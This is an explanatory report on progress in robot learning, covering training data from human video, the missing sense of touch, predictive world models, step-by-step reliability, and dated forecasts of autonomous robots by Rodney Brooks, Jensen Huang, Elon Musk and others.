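Filming people is much faster. Леви reports that more than 86,000 people a week contribute to Index through a phone app or wearable cameras, and that the collection grows by about 35 minutes of video every second. That's nearly six years of video a day. At this rate, Figure would need about 48 years to collect 100,000 years of video, or under five if the rate rose tenfold.

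Nobody knows whether robots need 100,000 years of data. An hour of video isn't equivalent to an hour of reading, and robot models now start from networks that have already learned from web text, images or video. Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much raw data through the eyes as a large language model gets from text. Four-year-olds are also much better with their hands than any robot.

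The gap remains, though. In Kareer and colleagues' experiments, human video helped only models already trained on varied robot data, so video alone probably can't close it. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough for paid work now, then collecting data while they do it.

Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, doubts that more data is the answer, and some experiments support him. Ai and colleagues trained several models on increasing amounts of laundry data, adding lower-quality recordings each time. More data could make the robot worse unless the recordings were labelled for quality and speed, in which case it kept improving. Ye and colleagues found that 500 hours of varied recordings led to 50 per cent progress on simple tasks, compared with 33 per cent for 500 hours of repetitive ones.

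Although these results count against collecting more of the same data, varied data evidently does help robots with new tasks, provided that the training method can use it. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of π0.7's robot data, its performance on new tasks dropped much more than when they removed a random fifth.

### What video leaves out

In a 2025 essay, Rodney Brooks, who led the Cog project, argued that today's humanoids won't learn dexterity from video because video doesn't record touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin. Brooks cites an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long as usual to pick up and light a match, even though they could see as well as before.

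He adds that AI learned to handle speech and images partly because engineers already had good ways of recording and preparing sound and pictures, and that they have no comparable tradition for touch. On this view, companies that film people are collecting the wrong data, and more of it won't help.

A detail of Kareer and colleagues' method supports Brooks's view. Their software couldn't reliably judge from video how far a hand was open around an object, so they left the grip out of the human data. The robot had to learn from robot recordings alone when to close its gripper.

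The best reply is that many useful tasks need less touch than one might think. π0.7 folded shirts using only camera images and its joint positions. Robots can also have touch sensors. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, which covers an earlier version of its system, describes a robot that takes readings from its fingertips and cameras in its palms.

Sensors don't fully answer the objection, because a model can't learn what their readings mean from phone video. It needs data from robots or from people wearing special equipment, which is scarcer. The tasks that remain hard also fit Brooks's argument fairly well. Ye and colleagues say that DreamZero struggles with work that needs accuracy finer than a centimetre, such as inserting a key. They attribute this to the way the model learns and to too few demonstrations of precise work, but people do such jobs largely by feel. Brooks's argument is therefore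 stronger for assembling small parts than for tidying toys.

### Predicting consequences

LeCun and Gill Pratt of the Toyota Research Institute have both called for robots with models that predict the consequences of actions. A VLA reacts to a scene with a movement that suited similar scenes in training. A robot that could predict consequences could compare several movements before making one, and reject any that would knock over a glass. It might then cope with a situation unlike any in its training data.

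DreamZero, which predicts the near future, did much better than VLAs on unfamiliar tasks. This doesn't prove that prediction was the reason, because DreamZero also started from a network trained on video, while the VLAs started from networks trained largely on still images and text. π0.7 also uses predicted pictures, which were essential for moving food from the microwave to the fridge, the reverse of what the robot had practised.

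DreamZero generates a single video of the future and the movements to match, without comparing alternatives. Most of its failures happened because the predicted video was wrong and the robot followed it accurately. LeCun's preferred design instead predicts what will happen if the robot makes a particular movement, and it predicts an abstract description of the scene rather than every pixel.

V-JEPA 2, a system of this kind, could plan simple handling tasks after 62 hours of robot data. Ye and colleagues object that such a system must spend time searching through possible actions while the robot is working, whereas DreamZero can issue new movements seven times a second. Speed matters when something is falling, but a slower search may be worthwhile before an action that can't be undone. DreamZero's memory lasts only about six seconds, so a long job would need a much longer memory or a separate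 planner.

### Moravec's paradox

Roboticists had an explanation for their slow progress long before VLAs existed. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts far more easily than a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Evolution has refined animals' senses and movements over hundreds of millions of years, so people use them without effort and don't notice how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning is much more recent and feels difficult to people, but that feeling is a poor guide to how difficult it is for a machine.

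Two events in November 2026 fit this pattern. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge had found with Claude. Days later, Artificial Analysis published its test of nine leading language models controlling a simulated humanoid, in which none of them got any laundry into the washing machine.

However, the paradox explains why physical skills came late and doesn't imply that robots can't acquire them. A robot doesn't have to repeat evolution if it can learn from people, who already have the skills that evolution produced. Goldberg's data gap offers another explanation for the same pattern, since people have written down a great deal of their reasoning but recorded very little of how they move.

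The two explanations can both be true, but if missing data is the main problem, robots should improve quickly as recordings accumulate. If Moravec's explanation matters more, even a huge collection of them may leave out much of what the nervous system does. The rise from 8.3 to 56 per cent in Figure's test favours the data explanation, at least for chores like folding towels.

### Reliability over many steps

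A robot that can do a chore in a new home about half the time is an impressive research result but a poor housekeeper. Long jobs make the problem worse. If a job has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and any failure ruins the job, then:

*chance of finishing = p^n*

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | Almost 0 |
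| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A robot that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes only about 37 per cent of its 100-step jobs. To finish about 90 per cent, it must get each step right 99.9 per cent of the time, which means making a tenth as many errors.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much Figure has to improve. Suppose Helix 2.5 tidied the living room 56 per cent of the time, its average for all three chores, and that putting away each of the 15 toys was one step. It would then have failed with about one toy in 26. To tidy the whole room 99 times out of 100, it could fail with only about one in 1,500.

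The formula underestimates the chance of success if the robot can notice a mistake and try again. For a step that succeeds 99 per cent of the time, allowing one retry cuts the failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, if the attempts are independent. With one retry per step, the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37 to 99 per cent. Gulf News reports Figure's claim that Helix 2.5 can recover from mistakes without human help. A person can also step in. Market Business News says that 1X, a rival company, plans to let owners book remote experts for jobs its home robot can't manage.

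Retrying helps least in unfamiliar surroundings, because the attempts are more likely to fail for the same reason. A robot that drops a towel by accident may well pick it up on the second try. But if it misjudges an unusual latch because nothing like it appeared in training, it will probably make the same mistake again.

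## Predictions of autonomous robots, and why some give no date

Leaders of robot and chip companies have given dates from 2026 to about 2035 for when robots will match people or work routinely in factories and homes. Figure's robot finished 56 per cent of its chores in unfamiliar homes. Others in the field think nobody can predict when robots will think for themselves, because nobody knows which discoveries are still missing. The industry's predictions have a poor record so far. But many people who expected AI to improve slowly have also been wrong lately, so missed dates don't show that capable robots are far away.

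### Why discoveries are hard to date

Rodney Brooks, who led the Cog project, set out the main argument for giving no date in an essay on mistakes in predicting AI (Brooks 2017). He thinks that human-like machine intelligence is possible in principle, but that nobody yet knows how to build it. Forecasters can't estimate how long an unknown discovery will take, because they have no idea what work it involves. The philosopher Karl Popper made a general version of this point in the 1950s, arguing that anyone who could predict what people will discover later would already know it.

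In Brooks's view, trends can't supply a date, because nothing makes discoveries arrive at a steady rate. The number of components on a chip doubled regularly for about fifty years because a circuit only has to detect whether a charge is present, and it can still do so with half as many electrons. AI research has no such physical reason to progress steadily. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, took thirty years of work to succeed, and Brooks says nobody saw its success coming.

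A regular trend can stop suddenly. Brooks used to show his laboratory's sponsors that the storage in a $400 iPod had doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. Ten more years of doubling would have given an iPod about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017. The best iPhone that year had 256 gigabytes, because 160 was already enough for most people's music and customers stopped asking for more.

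Brooks also distrusts demonstrations, because people routinely infer general competence from one performance. This works fairly well with other people but badly with machines. A person who says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park can also say what shape a Frisbee is and whether anyone can eat it. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could produce the label but couldn't answer those questions. In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, Brooks adds that a humanoid shape makes people more likely to overestimate a robot, because they expect something that looks human to do whatever a human can.

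Brooks was right about the programs of 2017, but within a few years vision-language models could easily answer questions like his Frisbee example. He also wrote then that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student after a month of classes, but language models now write working robot controllers. If nobody can date a discovery, it may come early or late, so the argument doesn't support his opinion, also from 2017, that general AI was "far, far further away" than many pundits thought.

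### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks does publish dates, though mostly of a cautious kind. On 1 January 2018 he made a list of predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review it every year until 2050. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, gives the eighth review. He uses three labels:

- **NET** (no earlier than) a year means that something will not happen before then.
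- **BY** a year means that it will have happened by then.
- **NIML** (not in my lifetime) means not before 2050.

The table sorts Brooks's main robot entries by the three meanings of "self-thinking": working without remote control, setting sub-goals, and understanding one's own existence. Brooks did not sort them this way himself.

| What the robot can do | Brooks's date | Closest meaning of "self-thinking" |
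|---|---|---|
| Get around almost any US home, with its steps and clutter | Laboratory demonstration NET 2026, expensive product NET 2030, affordable product NET 2035 | Works without remote control |
| Carry a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | Laboratory demonstration NET 2025, in service NET 2028 | Works without remote control |
| Help elderly people physically in several ways, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet | NET 2028 | Works without remote control, and sets some sub-goals |
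| Seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | Sets its own sub-goals |
| Have any real idea of its own existence, or understand that of humans as a six-year-old does | NIML | Understands its own existence |

Another entry, an AI system with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse (no earlier than 2030), fits none of the three. Brooks means a system for which no day repeats another, which is more about continuity than understanding.

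The predicted dates get later as the meaning of "autonomous" gets stronger, but robots haven't gained the abilities in that order. π0.5 can already split "clean the bedroom" into steps, a modest form of setting sub-goals, while no robot reliably does the care work that Brooks describes. A dog does much more than split up an instruction, since it notices what its owner needs without being told.

Brooks thinks his predictions held up pretty well but were "a little too optimistic". For example, he had hoped that a conversational agent with a long memory would be in use by 2025. He now doubts that the kind of package-delivery robot he described will enter service this decade. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (July 2026), Brooks declared the care and delivery predictions correct 18 months early. He had seen no demonstration of even one care task that worked "again and again".

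In the same update he wrote that nobody had shown a robot that could get around a cluttered home, and that the "homes" in humanoid videos were film sets with wide, clear walkways. Figure's test in 30 rented homes came two months later. It partly addresses his complaint because the homes were real, but Figure scored three chores and did not score the ability to get around a whole house with steps.

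The scoring method favours a sceptic. A NET 2028 prediction is wrong only if the robot arrives before 2028, so it counts as right even if the robot never arrives. Brooks's record is therefore good evidence against people who expected these robots by now, but weak evidence that he can predict whether they will arrive in 2035 or 2060. He also has a commercial interest, since his company Robust.AI makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for some work.

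The riskiest of Brooks's correct predictions counts partly against his own argument. In 2018 he predicted that the "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers had already published papers on it. Language models fitted the description in 2023, and the key paper had come out in 2017. Brooks didn't know it would be language models, and says he was lucky with the year. But he had put rough dates on an unknown advance by considering how long new ideas usually take to spread.

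Brooks explains this reasoning in his August 2026 essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He estimates that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically needs 20 years or more to spread widely, hardware takes longer, and reshaping an economy takes over 50 years. Between the first solid result and wide use, there is often a gold rush with big improvements every six months or so, and people mistake its speed for the speed of the whole process. Brooks first heard a talk about a self-driving car in 1987. In 2026, Waymo, the leading American service, was licensed for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco.

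A reader asked whether these cycles were getting shorter. Brooks answered that everyone makes the mistake of thinking "this time is different", because people want to live at a special moment. That may explain the belief, but it doesn't show that it is false. The rule is also hard to test, because the result depends heavily on when one starts counting. Language models took about six years to succeed if one counts from the 2017 paper, or 80 years if one counts from the first mathematical model of a neuron in 1943.

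### The industry's dates

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, has given some of the boldest forecasts. In January 2025 he said that a "ChatGPT moment" for robotics was around the corner, and a year later that it was "nearly here", as Goldman reports in *A year ago, Nvidia’s Jensen Huang said the ‘ChatGPT moment’ for robotics* (2026). In between, he called humanoid robots "a few-years-away problem" and expected factories to adopt them first, according to Reuters' *Nvidia CEO* (2025). When asked at the CES trade show in January 2026 how long humanoids would take to reach human-level ability, he answered "This year", according to TechSpot (2026).

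Less than four weeks of the year remain, and on any ordinary reading Huang's prediction hasn't come true. In late November, The Economist's *Robots will have a staggering economic impact* said that workable humanoids "do not look far off" but that robots still struggle to fold a bedsheet. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* cites a finding by the research firm Counterpoint that entertainment, research and data gathering accounted for over 60 per cent of the robots shipped from January to June. Huang didn't say which abilities he meant, so a defender could point to a few at which robots match people. His company sells chips that robot makers use.

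Elon Musk's forecasts for Optimus, Tesla's humanoid, are more specific and easier to check. In March 2025, Musk told Tesla's staff that the company hoped to build about 5,000 of the robots that year. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) quotes an October 2026 announcement in which Tesla called the robots then coming off its California line the first production-quality ones it had built. Any robots Tesla made in 2025 were therefore not ready for customers.

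The date for home sales has also slipped. NOWnews' *機器人管家12月買不到！馬斯克一字打槍「No」 家用版最快明年底* reports that in January 2026 Musk planned to start selling Optimus to consumers at the end of 2027. By October, the plan was to deliver the first robots to industrial customers at about that time, and to homes later. Asked on social media whether people could order one in December, Musk replied "No". At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December, he said he expected a useful Optimus, made at scale, around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

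Some reports state Musk's production figure more firmly than he did. ETV Bharat describes 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027 as his aim. But Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that Musk said reaching that rate would take at least a year and possibly longer, which makes late 2027 about the earliest date.

Musk also listed what Tesla still has to solve: the robot's AI, its mechanical design, and parts that may wear out after a month. He expects to have solved these around the end of 2027. Engineers can run gears until they fail and measure how quickly new designs improve, so a predicted date for more durable gears has some basis. The AI is harder to schedule because Tesla is still working through problems with its basic design and doesn't yet have the fleet of robots it plans to use to collect data.

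Several other forecasts are not yet due. According to Antena 3, Robert Playter, chief executive of Boston Dynamics, said in January 2026 that he expected robots in factories between 2028 and 2030, and really affordable home robots probably five years after that. *Los robots tendrán un impacto económico asombroso* (2026), Infobae's Spanish version of The Economist's November article, cites experts who think the first million humanoids could reach American homes in 5 to 15 years. Brooks mentions a humanoid company's chief executive who expects robots in 10 per cent of US households, or about 13 million homes, by 2030.

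Apart from that last forecast, these dates are fairly close to Brooks's. Playter's date for homes works out to 2033 to 2035, and the experts' to 2031 to 2041. Brooks expects an expensive robot that can get around most homes no earlier than 2030, and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. The million robots in the experts' forecast would be in fewer than 1% of American households, so even the early end of their range would fit his belief that hardware spreads slowly.

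Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, told the Hindustan Times that a robot able to assemble others like itself could arrive in less than two years. He argues that general AI already supplies the planning, so a robot will be able to do complex jobs as soon as its individual movements are reliable. Results from language models support his claim about planning, but nobody has shown the reliable movement that his date depends on.

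Sceptics can also make checkable forecasts. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, predicted that in 2026 home humanoids would be "all demo and very little product". That has mostly held, although Tau Robotics now charges $60 an hour to bring a cleaning humanoid to people's homes. The next forecast to check is from the Chinese carmaker XPeng, which says it will start mass production of its humanoid, IRON, in January 2027.

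### Remote operators

A robot can also appear to meet a forecast while a person does part of the work. Antena 3, citing Sky News, reports that many robots at CES in January 2026 could handle only simple situations, and that a person with a remote control took over when things got complicated. Brooks wrote the same month that humanoid companies published videos of robots handling objects by themselves but used remote operators whenever they demonstrated this in person. He added that all their plans for robots in customers' homes involved a remote person.

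The home robot NEO, from 1X, fits his description. It costs $20,000, and Engadget reports that human operators will at first have to watch through its cameras. Tesla has also been suspected of using hidden operators. According to NOWnews, Musk has promised an unedited video of Optimus, with no remote control and no single pre-written routine.

Brooks's general criticism was probably too broad by the autumn. Figure has posted hours of footage from its test homes, and language models directly controlled robot arms in Robocurve's independent tests. But those arms were on a bench, and Figure's footage is weaker evidence than a test in which a visitor hands the robot an object it has never seen.

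Self-driving taxis show how human help can go unnoticed until something goes wrong. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm this. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, the requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Brooks uses the term "hemming and hawing" for cases like this, where a company appears to have delivered what it promised but still has people helping behind the scenes.

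A person who occasionally confirms a decision for a Waymo car isn't driving it by remote control. Brooks proposes judging self-driving taxis mainly by how often people have to intervene, since that will determine whether the taxis make money. Robot forecasts would be much clearer if they used this measure too, for example by naming the year when a home robot will work an average of 100 hours between human interventions.

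Without such a figure, readers can infer little about autonomy from a sales forecast. The Hindustan Times points out that some robots may be profitable even if people operate them remotely, and that some companies already pay workers in low-wage countries to oversee small fleets of delivery vehicles. In principle, a million humanoids could be in American homes before any of them has even minimal autonomy.

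### Evidence that progress is faster than expected

Engadget reports that the humanoid Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, faster than Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58. This shows that robot legs and motors can outperform a human body at a very demanding task. The sprint also illustrates Brooks's distinction between performance and competence, because running on a flat track doesn't test whether the robot could step over a toy in a hallway.

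Recent forecasts of AI in general have mostly erred the other way, by underestimating progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions. The public and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, had expected far too little progress. AI experts came closer but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had expected models to score 32 per cent on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 per cent by September.

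These results weaken any argument that experienced people can safely assume slow progress. They apply only partly to robots, because the forecasts were about AI in general, and a robot also needs hardware and data about touch and movement. Huang and Musk also predicted dates for robots that proved more than slightly optimistic.

Prices have fallen quickly too. The Hindustan Times reports that the average price of humanoids from the Chinese company Unitree fell from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 166,400 in 2025. That is a factor of 3.6, though some of the drop may come from selling smaller models. Brooks argues in *Parallels* that robots can't get cheaper the way computers did. Engineers halved the current in a circuit about 22 times, cutting it by a factor of roughly four million, but a robot still has to lift real objects. He thinks robots might at best shrink to a quarter of their present size,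 and their prices with them. He is surely right that prices won't fall by a factor of four million, but Unitree's prices have already fallen by nearly as much as he thought possible, so his estimate looks too low.

The clearest evidence is the jump in robot-control scores since September, led by language models. Progress had been steady but much slower until then, and few people would have predicted the jump from the earlier trend.

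### Another year at the same pace

Playground used that jump to forecast results on the hardest tasks in RoboDojo-RC. The top language model now finishes one in ten of these tasks, at 30 minutes and $115 each. Playground calculates that if the pace of improvement since September held for another year, the top model would finish about nine in ten, in about 3 minutes and for $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter.

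The time and cost follow from the success rate:

*cost per finished task = cost per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed*

If one attempt in ten succeeds and a finished task costs $115, each attempt costs about $11.50. If nine in ten succeeded, a finished task would cost just under $13 ($11.50 ÷ 0.9) and take a little over 3 minutes instead of 30. All of the saving would come from fewer failures, with no change in the model's speed or cost per attempt.

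The success rate itself depends on how fast the ratings rise. With a doubling every five weeks, the leading system's odds of outscoring π0 would double 10.4 times in a year, which is a rise by a factor of 2^10.4, or about 1,350. If the odds of finishing a task rose by as much, they would go from 1 in 9 to about 150 to 1, which is a success rate of over 99 per cent. Playground's projection is lower, so it evidently expects success on hard tasks to rise more slowly than the ratings. This rule comes close to both of its projections:

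*odds of finishing a task in a year ≈ (1 ÷ 9) × (rise in rating odds)^0.6*

The rule was reconstructed from the results and may not be Playground's method, but it shows how much the forecast depends on the doubling time. The middle row uses a figure from Infobae's version of the Economist article, which says that language models' physical ability doubles every two months by one measure. Playground may have used a different measure.

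| Doubling time | Rise in odds over a year | Share of the hardest tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | About 1,350 times | 89% |
| 2 months | 64 times | 57% |
| 5 months | About 5 times | 23% |

The prediction in the top row requires ten more doublings at five weeks each. So far there have been about two and a half, mostly because of two models. Playground reports that dedicated robot models are still improving at the slower two-year pace. If the laboratories have started fine-tuning their language models for robots, as Playground believes, some of the jump may be a one-time gain from training that nobody had done before.

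The link between ratings and success on hard tasks must also stay the same. A model that succeeds one time in ten on average can still fail every time at some tasks, like the laundry in Artificial Analysis's humanoid test. Multiplying the odds of success doesn't help with a task whose odds are zero. If many of the remaining tasks are like that, progress will slow as models run out of easier ones to master.

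Finally, the cost and length of an attempt have to stay about the same. Both could rise if better models spend more time reasoning, or fall, as they did when new controls let GPT-6.2 Astra stand up bottles in a quarter of the time.

A trend can continue even if its record is short. Gordon Moore had only four data points when he predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling for ten years. The trend lasted 50 years, though the doubling slowed. At least anyone will be able to check Playground's forecast in November 2027. Even if it comes true, it covers only the tasks in one benchmark, and a robot that fails at one hard task in ten would still need someone nearby.

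### When refusing to give a date makes sense

At the end of 2017, when Bitcoin's price was around $14,000, Brooks nearly predicted when it would fall to $200. He left the prediction out because he had no expertise in that market and its current state made no sense to him. His decision was sound, and also lucky, because the price never fell that far. A forecaster has good reason to give no date when nobody can list the missing steps or measure progress towards them, and past cases offer no useful guide.

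Forecasters can often give a range even when they can't give a date. Suppose, purely for illustration, that major discoveries in robotics arrive at random, on average once every ten years. The chance of at least one within *t* years is then:

*P = 1 − e^(−t ÷ 10)*

If a robot needs several such discoveries, one after another, the wait gets longer and less certain:

| Discoveries needed | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
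|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 7 years | 23 years |
| 2 | 5 years | 17 years | 39 years |
| 4 | 17 years | 37 years | 67 years |

Brooks would reject the assumption that discoveries arrive at a steady average rate, and nobody knows how many are missing, so the true uncertainty is greater than any row of the table shows. This widens the range of plausible dates in both directions. Someone who doesn't know whether one discovery is missing or four shouldn't promise autonomous robots within the next few years or rule them out.

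The case for giving no date is weakest for chores like folding towels, because people can define the task, count successes and track how the success rate changes, as Figure did when it added video training. These figures give forecasters some evidence, though their forecasts may still be wrong. Forecasts for care work are less certain because, as far as Brooks knows, no robot has reliably done even one part of it.

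Refusing to give a date is a way to avoid being wrong if no result could count against the view. The distinction between performance and competence is useful, but a sceptic could use it to dismiss any success, however broad. Optimists have the same problem when they use phrases like "nearly here". Brooks himself warned in 2017 that claims about technology so advanced that it seems like magic can never be refuted. The same is true of the claim that autonomous robots still need one more unnamed discovery, if it is repeated after every advance.

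In July Brooks made his prediction about driverless taxis easier to refute by agreeing to count services with remote helpers. His forecast for robot hands is harder to refute. He predicts that their "deployable dexterity" will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. The Hindustan Times reports that the best robot hands already match or surpass human dexterity, though not sensitivity. Brooks and the newspaper could both claim to be right, because neither specifies a test. A better forecast would name the task, the setting, the number of trials and the help allowed. For example, a sceptic might predict that before 2032 no robot will help 20 different people out of bed in their own homes, 100 times each, without a fall or a remote operator.

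Such a test is much harder to write for a robot that understands its own existence. Brooks's comparison with a six-year-old suggests asking the robot questions a child can answer, but a language model can already answer many of them, and he wouldn't accept that as understanding. Until people agree on what evidence would count, they can't check a predicted date for such a robot or Brooks's "not in my lifetime."
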